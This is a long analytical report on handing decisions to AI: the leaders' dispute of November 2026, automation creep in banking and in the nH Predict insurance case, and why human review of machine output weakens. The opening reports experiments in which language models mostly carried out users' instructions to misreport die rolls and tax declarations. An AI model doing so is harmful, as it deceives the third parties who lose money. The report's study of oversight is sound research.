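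The fourth study used a tax task in which people declared their earnings and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines for slightly more dishonesty. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for complete cheating.

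Warnings helped to varying degrees. After a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly obeyed dishonest instructions in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting rolls, added at the end of the user's instruction, worked best. This would be awkward for a company to apply, because it would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and explicitly forbid it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were a few cents, and nobody had to deal with an unhappy customer or a regulator.

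Even so, the results suggest a reason for keeping people in a chain of decisions that is absent from the philosophical arguments. Executives who want something improper done have usually needed subordinates to do it, and some subordinates refuse or report it. Replacing them with machines that obey removes that obstacle. Developers can train machines to refuse, so this reason is not permanent, but then the developer decides what the company's machines will refuse to do. The experiments also suggest that people may find a responsibility gap convenient. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that let users claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

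### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached a consensus. They believed people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Critics warned that this view could gradually erode human free will.

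Rivals had already criticised the idea without naming the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the offer of a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future".

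Anthropic disputed the Axios report. A spokesperson said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then responded in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He wrote that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted to surrender human free will, and that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek.

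Amodei argues that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security, even if autocracy made better or faster decisions than democracy, as its defenders have claimed for millennia. He doubts that it does, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. The argument is stronger for states than for companies, because employees do not elect the board that may close their plant. They could still object to a machine making that decision, because a board answers to owners and courts in ways that a machine does not.

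The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to people. His post separates governing from carrying out a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The February remark may be about tasks, but the prediction about leaders is harder to read that way. Many organisational decisions are also both. Choosing 600 people for redundancy, for example, is a task for the personnel department and an exercise of power over those people.

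Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that Amodei in turn accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. All three companies sell systems that take over work from people, and Anthropic had joined the stock market a week earlier, so each leader had a commercial reason to sound reassuring. In the published exchanges, none of them listed the decisions that people must keep. Amodei came closest when he wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". He did not specify how much human involvement would be enough, and Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

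## How a machine's advice gradually becomes the decision

The company heads who argued in November 2026 disagreed about a handover that somebody would propose and others could oppose. Organisations can also hand control to a machine without anyone proposing it. A bank's loan officers may begin by reading an AI system's advice on each application and, a few years later, sign whatever it recommends, while the bank's rules still give the decision to the officers. This is automation creep, and it has three conditions:

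- Real authority has moved from people to the machine.
- Formal authority has stayed with the people who had it.
- Nobody with the power to order the transfer decided on it.

The first condition is the hardest to check, because agreement alone does not establish it. Officers who accept 98 of 100 recommendations may be deferring to the system, or they and the system may both be reading the accounts correctly. To find out, the bank has to know what the officers would have done if the advice had been different. If they would have refused a sound firm because the system recommended it, the system controls that decision.

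Open delegation fails the second and third conditions. A bank's board might formally allow the system to approve loans below 20,000 euros by itself. Formal authority then moves together with real authority, and the directors can explain the change or revoke it. Tomašev and colleagues want every delegation to specify roles and boundaries in this way. An open delegation can still be unwise. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, often based on averaged income, and a Royal Commission found it unlawful. It looks more like open delegation than gradual creep because the government introduced it as a programme, although The Decision Lab presents it as a case of creep.

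Function creep means putting a tool to new uses. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers who used ChatGPT to help draft a brief also relied on it for precedents. A court sanctioned them in 2023 because the precedents did not exist. Automation creep can happen without any new use, as when the bank's system keeps giving the same kind of advice about the same kind of loan while the officers' part in the decision shrinks.

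Trust earned by a good record is a belief about how reliable a tool is, which is different from letting the tool decide. Loan officers can rightly trust a system's cash-flow forecasts and still decide each loan themselves. A bank can also drift into following a system that nobody has tested. If the system deserves the trust and the officers have stopped deciding, the bank probably has a sensible arrangement that it never chose, and it can correct this by openly delegating the decisions to the system.

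### Six steps from advice to decision

Suppose a bank has 20 officers who decide whether to renew loans to small firms. Each handles six files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 75 minutes per file. The bank buys a system that reads a firm's accounts and advises renewal or refusal. This second opinion is cheap and catches mistakes. The officers keep their authority as long as they form a view before they see the advice, and the software can enforce this by hiding the recommendation until they have recorded their own view.

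A later version of the software fills in the decision box with the recommendation by default. This saves typing, and the officer would usually have entered the same thing. But an officer who is tired or distracted now accepts the recommendation by doing nothing. The organisation could reverse the change in an afternoon by having the box start blank.

Next, the bank's auditors ask for a written reason whenever an officer disagrees with the system. This can help catch officers who override a refusal as a favour to a friend. However, it also makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, as Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings does. The bank could offset this by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

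Managers then need a way to compare officers. The quality of a loan takes years to emerge, but the bank can count every week how often each officer departs from the computer's recommendations, so it starts to **measure staff against those recommendations**. An officer who is right to disagree now looks like a poor performer. Scoring officers on how their loans turn out and on the system errors they catch would remove the pressure to agree, though the bank would have to wait longer for the scores.

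When officers usually agree with the machine, careful reading looks wasteful. The bank starts accepting applications online, the volume grows to 600 files a day, and only eight officers remain to handle them. Each now has 75 files a day and six minutes per file. If an officer disagrees with one recommendation in ten and takes 15 minutes to write each reason, the reasons take nearly two hours and leave four and a half minutes per file. Under the same rule, an officer with six files a day spent about nine minutes writing reasons. Tomašev and colleagues recommend finding out how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. The bank could likewise cap the number of files per officer, or openly automate the smallest loans and use the time saved on the rest.

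Finally, **the bank loses skill and staff**. Experienced officers retire, and trainees learn to run the software instead of reading accounts. The bank saves on salaries immediately, but the cost, part of what some call automation debt, doesn't appear in the budget until the system fails or the bank wants to replace it. Rebuilding the skill then takes years. The bank can prevent this loss by having some officers regularly decide files without the system.

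This sequence is a simplified model, and an organisation may skip steps or take them in another order, but it explains how the third condition of creep can hold. The software designer wanted less typing, the auditors wanted records, the managers wanted a measure and the finance director wanted savings. Each made a defensible decision, and none of them decided that the system should choose which firms get loans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes every step easier, but the process would work without it because each step makes it harder for staff to disagree with the system.

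### nH Predict and the end of a nursing-home stay

The best-documented dispute over this kind of transfer concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts nursing-home stays. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. Its maker, NaviHealth, reviews care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American government's health insurance for older people. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the tool for the health news site STAT, using internal documents, court filings and interviews with former employees.

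In 2019 the algorithm nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments cited the figure repeatedly, and one of its medical directors then cited it when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage. The denial came two days later, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

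Each person who passed the figure on could describe their own part as modest. The assessors reported an estimate, the medical director considered it along with other things, and the insurer relied on the medical director. The match between 16.6 days and the 17th day suggests that the estimate had a lot of influence, but a single match could be a coincidence. Data from many patients would be stronger evidence. People recover at very different speeds, so if doctors judged each patient's condition, payments should end on dates scattered around the estimates. If the dates clustered tightly on the predicted day, the estimates were probably determining when payments ended.

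Walter's case predates both UnitedHealth Group's purchase of NaviHealth in 2020 and the targets that made the program notorious. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the program projected. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the program projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

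One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If the program projected 17 days for each of 27 patients, a 3 per cent margin would allow almost 14 extra days in total, and a 1 per cent margin fewer than five. Under the 1 per cent margin, one patient who needed another week would put the case manager over the target unless others left early. Such a target also makes the program look accurate, because if staff keep stays within 1 per cent of the projection, the projection will appear correct whatever the patients needed.

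The same reporting describes other steps in the sequence. A training document included a reply for staff to use when a nursing home thought a patient could not safely leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" Former employees said that managers questioned staff who repeatedly sought longer stays, and that physician reviewers turned down most requests. When staff complained about one such physician, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". These accounts come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. The one Ross and Herman name, Amber Lynch, had lost her job for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. But the documents support what the employees said about the target. Several of the employees also thought the program useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

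UnitedHealth disputes this account. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company states that care coordinators may approve coverage but may not deny it, and that a physician reviews each patient's clinical information before any denial. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians. On paper, this makes care harder to refuse than to grant. The company told STAT that the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, drew on company-wide data and never governed an individual patient's care. It also argues that most people would rather be at home, and nursing homes have in the past kept some patients longer than they needed. A tool that shortens needless stays helps those patients.

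Everyone agrees that the physicians have formal authority. The two accounts conflict on whether the physicians use it, and a federal court in Minnesota may eventually have to settle that. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose cover ended after about 19 days, sued in November 2023, and other families joined, though not Walter's. The judge dismissed most of the claims but kept two that rest on the insurance contract. In its policy documents, the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise.

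In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict program works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce coordinators' performance evaluations from November 2017 onwards and records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. The court reasoned that changes in incentives, discipline and denials after the program was introduced could be evidence of a broken promise. It cited a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. That comparison does not separate the program's effect from the effect of hiring a company whose business was to cut costs.

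These documents could also show whether this is a case of automation creep. If executives meant the program to replace physicians' judgement, somebody chose to hand over the decisions and concealed it. The case fits the definition much better if executives approved a savings goal, a projected date and a heavy caseload for separate reasons. In both cases, the last step seems not to have happened, since the company still employs thousands of clinicians who could decide without the program.

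The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 18 denials were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the 9,980 unchallenged denials were. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90 per cent. It could still be high, because many patients were too ill to appeal.

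The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In September 2026 the company denied all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December to request certification and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may slip, because a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended one of the families' earlier deadlines and told the two sides to propose new dates for the others. Since 2024, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from ending care based on a prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first, but a clinician whose employer counts the days past the predicted date may still feel pressure to end care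 by then.

### How a board can approve what it never examined

Insurers and banks decide thousands of similar cases, so targets and caseloads can be a large part of why staff defer to a machine's advice. A board voting on one acquisition has neither, but it can also lose real authority. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) proposes a theory of how this happens. Analysts, AI systems and managers each rework an analysis before an executive approves it. Hill calls the loss of important assumptions, doubts and dissent along the way **qualification attrition**. In his example, an analyst finds, with only moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and one supplier remains available. By the time the finding reaches the executive, it reads "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

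Attrition can occur even in a 200-page report if the crucial condition is buried, while a one-page summary can keep every condition that matters. Attrition leaves a **formation–authorisation gap**, the difference between the grounds that would justify a commitment and the grounds that the person approving it can find, understand and challenge.

In the plant example, an agent might forecast that closure will save 40 million euros a year if a sister plant can absorb the orders. A manager drops that condition to fit the board paper onto two pages, and the directors debate the closure for three hours without hearing of it. Hill's main claim is that competent contributions can add up to a badly founded decision, as they do here without anyone being lazy or deferring blindly to a machine.

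An analysis can quickly lose its qualifications as people summarise it for the board. Suppose, for illustration, that it has five important qualifications and goes through four rounds of summarising, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing any given qualification. Each qualification then has a 66 per cent chance of reaching the board, but the chance that all five do is only 12 per cent. Managers have always summarised for their superiors, so the problem is older than AI, but Hill argues that AI can make it worse by producing complete-looking summaries faster and in greater numbers.

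The theory makes four predictions:

- The more qualifications an organisation loses between analysis and approval, the wider the gap becomes, even if everyone's work is competent.
- A wider gap makes decisions on poor grounds more likely, even when the original analysis is equally good and people relied on it sensibly.
- In ambiguous situations, a challenge based on independent evidence protects against this better than extra outputs that share the same premises.
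- Closing the gap, while keeping a real power to intervene, does more for accountability than adding another human signature.

Hill assigns executives four corresponding tasks: setting limits on where AI may contribute, challenging the AI's framing of a problem, adjusting how much they rely on it to fit the evidence, and making sure that whoever approves a decision can explain and change it. In the plant's case, a director would probably learn more by phoning the sister plant's manager than by asking three language models to review the same board paper.

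Nobody has tested the theory. Hill suggests giving executives the same analysis with and without its qualifications, and comparing AI summaries with ordinary human ones. The second comparison matters because a language model told to preserve every caveat may do so better than a manager in a hurry. Hill also concedes that if the gap predicts nothing beyond the quality of the analysis, the theory merely combines existing ideas. The theory explains how a board loses real authority, but it is limited as an account of automation creep because that authority may pass to the manager who wrote the summary rather than to a machine.

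### How much authority organisations report

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) includes results from a 2025 BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* survey of 2,102 people. The figures below combine respondents who answered "a great extent" with those who answered "a lot".

| In the respondent's organisation | In 2025 | Expected in three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems have decision-making authority | 10% | 35% |
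| AI systems work independently from humans | 37% | 57% |
| AI systems work with ambiguous inputs | 14% | 39% |

The rise from 10 to 35 per cent will be open delegation if companies explicitly decide to grant the new authority. The gap between the first two rows is more relevant to creep. At least 27 per cent of respondents described AI that works largely independently but has little authority to decide. Much of this may be harmless, since an agent can reconcile invoices alone without settling anything important, but these are also the organisations where real authority could most easily shift unnoticed. The survey can't measure how often this has happened, because people don't report a shift they haven't noticed. The 35 per cent figure is also only a forecast by people whose companies are investing in AI.

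BCG's 2026 survey of 2,360 executives found that 41 per cent ranked a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions among their top three worries about AI, down seven percentage points from a year earlier. Companies may have improved their controls, or executives may have grown used to not understanding AI decisions. Executives could choose only three worries, so some may have replaced this one with a newer one.

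### Whether small steps are prudent learning

A defender of gradual automation can reply that sensible organisations have always worked this way. They give a new employee small tasks, check the work, and check less as good results accumulate, without seeking board approval at each stage. Small steps also limit the damage if a system turns out to be poor, whereas a formal transfer on a single day would expose every customer at once. If the system ends up choosing better than the officers did, borrowers benefit even if nobody recorded the change.

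Much of this is right, and it is a good argument against requiring formal approval for every minor extension of a tool. But learning requires evidence that could have counted against the system. Once officers follow its advice by default, their agreement no longer provides that evidence. Refused loans don't provide it either, because the bank never finds out which of the refused firms would have repaid.

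A clean record can mislead a bank as well as a board, even if officers have carefully checked 100 recommendations. A system with a 3 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 right, and at 600 files a day it would average 18 wrong decisions daily. The 100 files may also have been routine, in which case the officers would have learned little about how the system handles a firm with unusual accounts.

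A prudent organisation also keeps the ability to go back. The bank can easily blank the decision box or drop the agreement score, but it can't quickly rehire officers who know how to read accounts, so it should demand far stronger evidence before losing them than it did before buying the system. Small steps hide this difference because people tend to compare each step with the one before. Moving a target from 3 per cent to 1 per cent looks like a minor adjustment, but the new target is much further from nH Predict's original purpose, which was to help people plan a patient's care.

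An organisation can keep most of the benefits of gradual learning by setting a date to decide how much to delegate to the system. Once a year, for example, the bank could ask experienced officers to decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's advice. It could also approve some of the loans that the system would refuse, and compare the results. The board would then either openly delegate those loan decisions to the system or give the officers the time to make them. Some companies may prefer to avoid this choice, since customers can gain extra legal rights when a machine officially makes the decision. In Europe, the SCHUFA ruling weakens that motive because it treats a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders draw strongly on it.

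## Why human review weakens as machines improve

In human review, a person checks a machine's output and has the power to change or reject it. For example, a bank may keep loan officers to check its system's advice, which requires them to keep reading the files. Reading closely helps the bank only when the system has made a mistake, so as the system improves, it changes the outcome less often.

Reviewers miss mistakes for different reasons. They may not check the output, because checking takes effort and rarely turns up a mistake. They may check it but accept it too readily, which is automation bias. Or they may check carefully and still fail, because a good machine's mistakes are hard to see. Better incentives can get reviewers to check, but they do little to help reviewers recognise these mistakes.

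### The price of attention

Suppose the bank pays an officer a reward *R* for every file that ends up right. The system errs with probability *p*. The officer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs the officer *e*²/2 in time and tedium, and catches a mistake, if the file contains one, with probability *e*. A file ends up wrong only if the system errs and the officer misses it, so the officer's expected gain per file is

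*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the officer's expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*, so the officer stops adding effort when *e* = *Rp*. If the error rate *p* falls to a tenth of its previous level, the bank must multiply the reward *R* by ten to keep effort at 0.5, the level at which the officer catches half of the mistakes.

| System's error rate | Reward needed per correct file | Average pay per file | Mistakes caught per 100,000 files | Pay per mistake caught |
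|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 5,000 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 500 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 50 | 999,500 |

Nearly all of this money rewards the officer for files that the system got right unaided. Few banks would pay it, perhaps rightly. If a wrong file costs the bank 5, effort of 0.5 is worthwhile at an error rate of 10 per cent but wasteful at 0.1 per cent. At the lower rate, a wrong file would have to cost at least 500 to justify the same effort. When mistakes are cheap, it is right to check less as the machine improves. The difficulty arises with high-stakes decisions, where mistakes are rare but very expensive.

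Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends it to any payment that depends only on how many answers are right, including spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons between reviewers. If reviewers earn a fixed amount more for each correct answer, their average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the machine's error rate. More elaborate rules might do better, but for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, average pay must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. As the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second threefold. Both grow without limit as errors vanish, which Yin and colleagues call **incentive collapse**.

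Their proof relies on two conditions that might not hold in every organisation. One is that pay can never be negative. If the bank paid the officer a fixed fee of 0.40 per file and a fine of 500 applied to each missed mistake, the officer's effort would still be 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the fines would average only 0.25 per file. Professional liability works somewhat like this. But the fine is more than a thousand times the fee, and few employees would accept that risk or be able to pay.

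The other condition is that one payment rule has to keep working however accurate the machine becomes. A bank that knows the error rate is 0.1 per cent could pay the officer a bonus of 824 for each batch of 1,000 files with no mistakes. This would also keep effort at 0.5, at an average cost of 0.50 per file. But the officer would lose the bonus on 39 per cent of batches despite working as hard as the bank wanted, and someone would have to establish the right answer for all 1,000 files. If the machine's error rate then halved, effort would fall to about 0.29 until the bank changed the terms. These schemes make attention affordable in theory, but they require either very large penalties or a lot of checking.

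### Planting mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, the **sentinel case**, which is a test case with a known answer and a planted machine error. Suppose that 5 per cent of the officer's files are sentinels, that the officer cannot tell which, and that the bank pays a bonus of 10 for each one corrected. Extra effort then raises expected pay at a rate of 0.05 × 10, so the officer chooses *e* = 0.5. This calculation does not include the system's own error rate, so effort stays at 0.5 whether the system errs once in ten files or once in a million. The bonuses cost the bank 0.25 per file on average.

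Planting mistakes in the files works by making mistakes common again. In 1,000 files from a system with a 0.1 per cent error rate, an officer would see about 50 planted mistakes and one genuine one. The bank has to pay for creating the planted mistakes and for the time officers spend on them, and it must ensure that none of them reaches a customer.

How well sentinels work depends largely on whether reviewers can recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of making them. The organisation can alter the machine's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial. Or it can reuse past outputs that reviewers have already corrected. These contain real machine mistakes, but they become scarcer as the machine improves, and a new model may not make the same mistakes as the old one. If officers come to believe that an ordinary-looking file has only a 4 per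 cent chance of being a sentinel, their effort on it falls to 0.4. If they can spot every sentinel at a glance, the bank's test results will look excellent even though officers have no reason to check any other file.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by about 80 and 70 per cent respectively. But the reviewers were simulated, and a formula set their effort. The savings therefore depend on people responding as the theory predicts, which the tests did not examine.

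Sentinels also work only where somebody already knows the right answer. The manufacturer could insert a wrong severance total in a draft board paper, but not a wrong decision about the plant itself, because nobody knows the right one. A director who checks every sum may still never ask whether the company should have considered a refit.

### When deferring is the sensible choice

Reviewers can defer too much even when mistakes are common and they know exactly how good the machine is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out costs effort λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, the person does best by accepting whenever

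*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

With γ and β both at 1 and λ at 0.2, the last term is 0.1, so a reviewer who would be right 85 per cent of the time accepts advice that is right only 76 per cent of the time. This choice is reasonable because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort at that rate of pay. Telling the reviewer more about the AI's weaknesses would therefore not change it.

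Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this by paying for independent work. They asked 180 people to identify the contents of distorted photographs, with AI advice available, for at most £1.80 each. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image.

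The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. The flat bonus backfired because participants sacrificed accuracy to earn it, and it paid them to ignore the AI even where the AI was better. An organisation that simply rewards disagreement should expect the same. The targeted bonus works only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate, and it does not protect against mistakes the AI makes confidently.

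In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) explain why checking may stop suddenly. In their model, a worker chooses what share of the work to give to an AI and how hard to check the AI's output. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change can switch the worker from one to the other.

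In Huang and colleagues' example parameters, a worker is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker values success at 8 and failure at −6. Suppose the worker is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, and the effort of doing the task personally subtracts 1.3. Doing the task is then worth 3.2 to the worker, and passing it to the AI unchecked 3.1. If the AI's accuracy rises to 66 per cent, passing it on becomes worth 3.24. The worker then delegates everything, so the small improvement in the AI lowers the employer's success rate from 75 to 66 per cent. Workers who are good at checking can gain from the same AI, since they delegate and still catch its mistakes. The manager in Athey and colleagues' model, who works less as the AI improves, responds to a similar incentive.

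All of this is theory about people who calculate. Experiments have to show whether real reviewers behave this way, or worse.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles, and some could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. Gizmodo gives an example of this type of puzzle. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is five minutes, though many people want to say 100.

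People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent, according to the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

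Shaw and Nave call this **cognitive surrender**, adopting the AI's answer instead of constructing one. They present it as broader than automation bias, but for a reviewer the effect is the same. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

When Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right, the share of faulty answers that people rejected rose from about 20 to 42 per cent. The rise supports the incentive theories. Those theories have more trouble explaining the faulty answers that people still accepted, because each person answered only about seven questions, so mistakes were much more common than in a well-tested system. Participants may have assumed that the chatbot was as reliable as the ones they used at home, in which case their behaviour was rational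 for the error rate they expected, but that rate was too low.

The same figures also support relying on the machine. If people gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, access to it raises their overall accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time and people used it in the same way, the average gain would be 23 points. Surrender is therefore a good strategy for answering puzzles correctly, but not for a reviewer whose job is to catch the 5 per cent of answers that are wrong.

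### Mistakes that are hard to see

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) concerns face-recognition software, which sometimes judges that photographs of two different people show the same person. Operators reduce these false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before the software declares a match, so the mistakes that remain involve people who look very much alike. The reviewers in the study never saw the software's verdict, so automation bias cannot explain the results.

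The researchers took false matches made by four commercial algorithms at different security settings. They asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs of photographs each, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Volunteers missed 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the lower security setting and 21 per cent at the higher one. Misses therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from about 91 to 79 per cent. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this as detection falling by more than half.

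The whole arrangement is much safer at the stricter setting, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the false matches that remain. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would miss about 85. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and they would miss about two. An organisation that looked only at its reviewers' detection rate would wrongly conclude that the stricter setting was less safe. An organisation that kept reviewers at the stricter setting would also be wrong to assume that they still caught more than nine mistakes in ten.

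The volunteers also missed many genuine matches, recognising only 67 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person. If 1,000 reported matches included ten false ones, reviewers with these success rates would catch eight of the ten and reject more than 300 genuine matches. The experiment probably exaggerates this problem. The researchers chose the genuine pairs that the software rated least alike, and counted "not sure" as a judgement that the people were different. Volunteers may also have leaned towards "different" because most of the pairs were. Still, the experiment shows why an organisation should count how many correct matches its reviewers reject as well as how many false ones they catch.

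Reviewers' miss rate was almost twice as high for one of the four algorithms as for another, although all four were about equally accurate. A buyer could therefore choose the one whose mistakes people notice most easily. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers. They also warn that staff at a real checkpoint often see the software's verdict, which could make them less likely to notice a false match. This automation bias would add to the difficulty of the task.

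### Professionals with discretion

Experienced staff making real decisions have so far deferred less than volunteers solving puzzles. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a selective American university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 predicting the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

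Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores made admission only 0.42 percentage points more likely, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores had no consistent effect either. If officers had deferred to the score, applicants would have done clearly better when the higher one appeared.

The experiment can rule out effects above roughly one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, so the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues note that officers may have discounted small differences between scores or given the scores little attention. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved time, not as a recommendation. The result shows that an algorithm's presence need not determine what experts decide,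 but not that the experts would catch its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also cite two studies that examined mistakes directly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. Adding the human increased uptake of the automated system but decreased its accuracy. An organisation could therefore add a reviewer, see complaints fall, and make worse decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging results at a child-welfare hotline, where staff knew things about the family that the algorithm's risk score left out. They were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

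Judges have received algorithmic advice for years, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence. Most of it comes from the United States, where tools estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. The review concludes that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that judges often override them and show no sign of over-relying on them. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's advice 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no advice. Presumably they would have made most of those decisions anyway. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time, whereas their influence would have grown if judges had gradually become more deferential.

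This is good evidence that people don't always give in to machines, but weaker evidence about accurate machines. The tools in these courts mostly rely on a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. In one review, pretrial tools ranked a defendant who offended or absconded above one who did not between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A judge who uses such a tool will regularly see it fail, and so has good reason to keep thinking. If it were right 99 times in 100, the judge's incentives would be closer to those of the loan officer.

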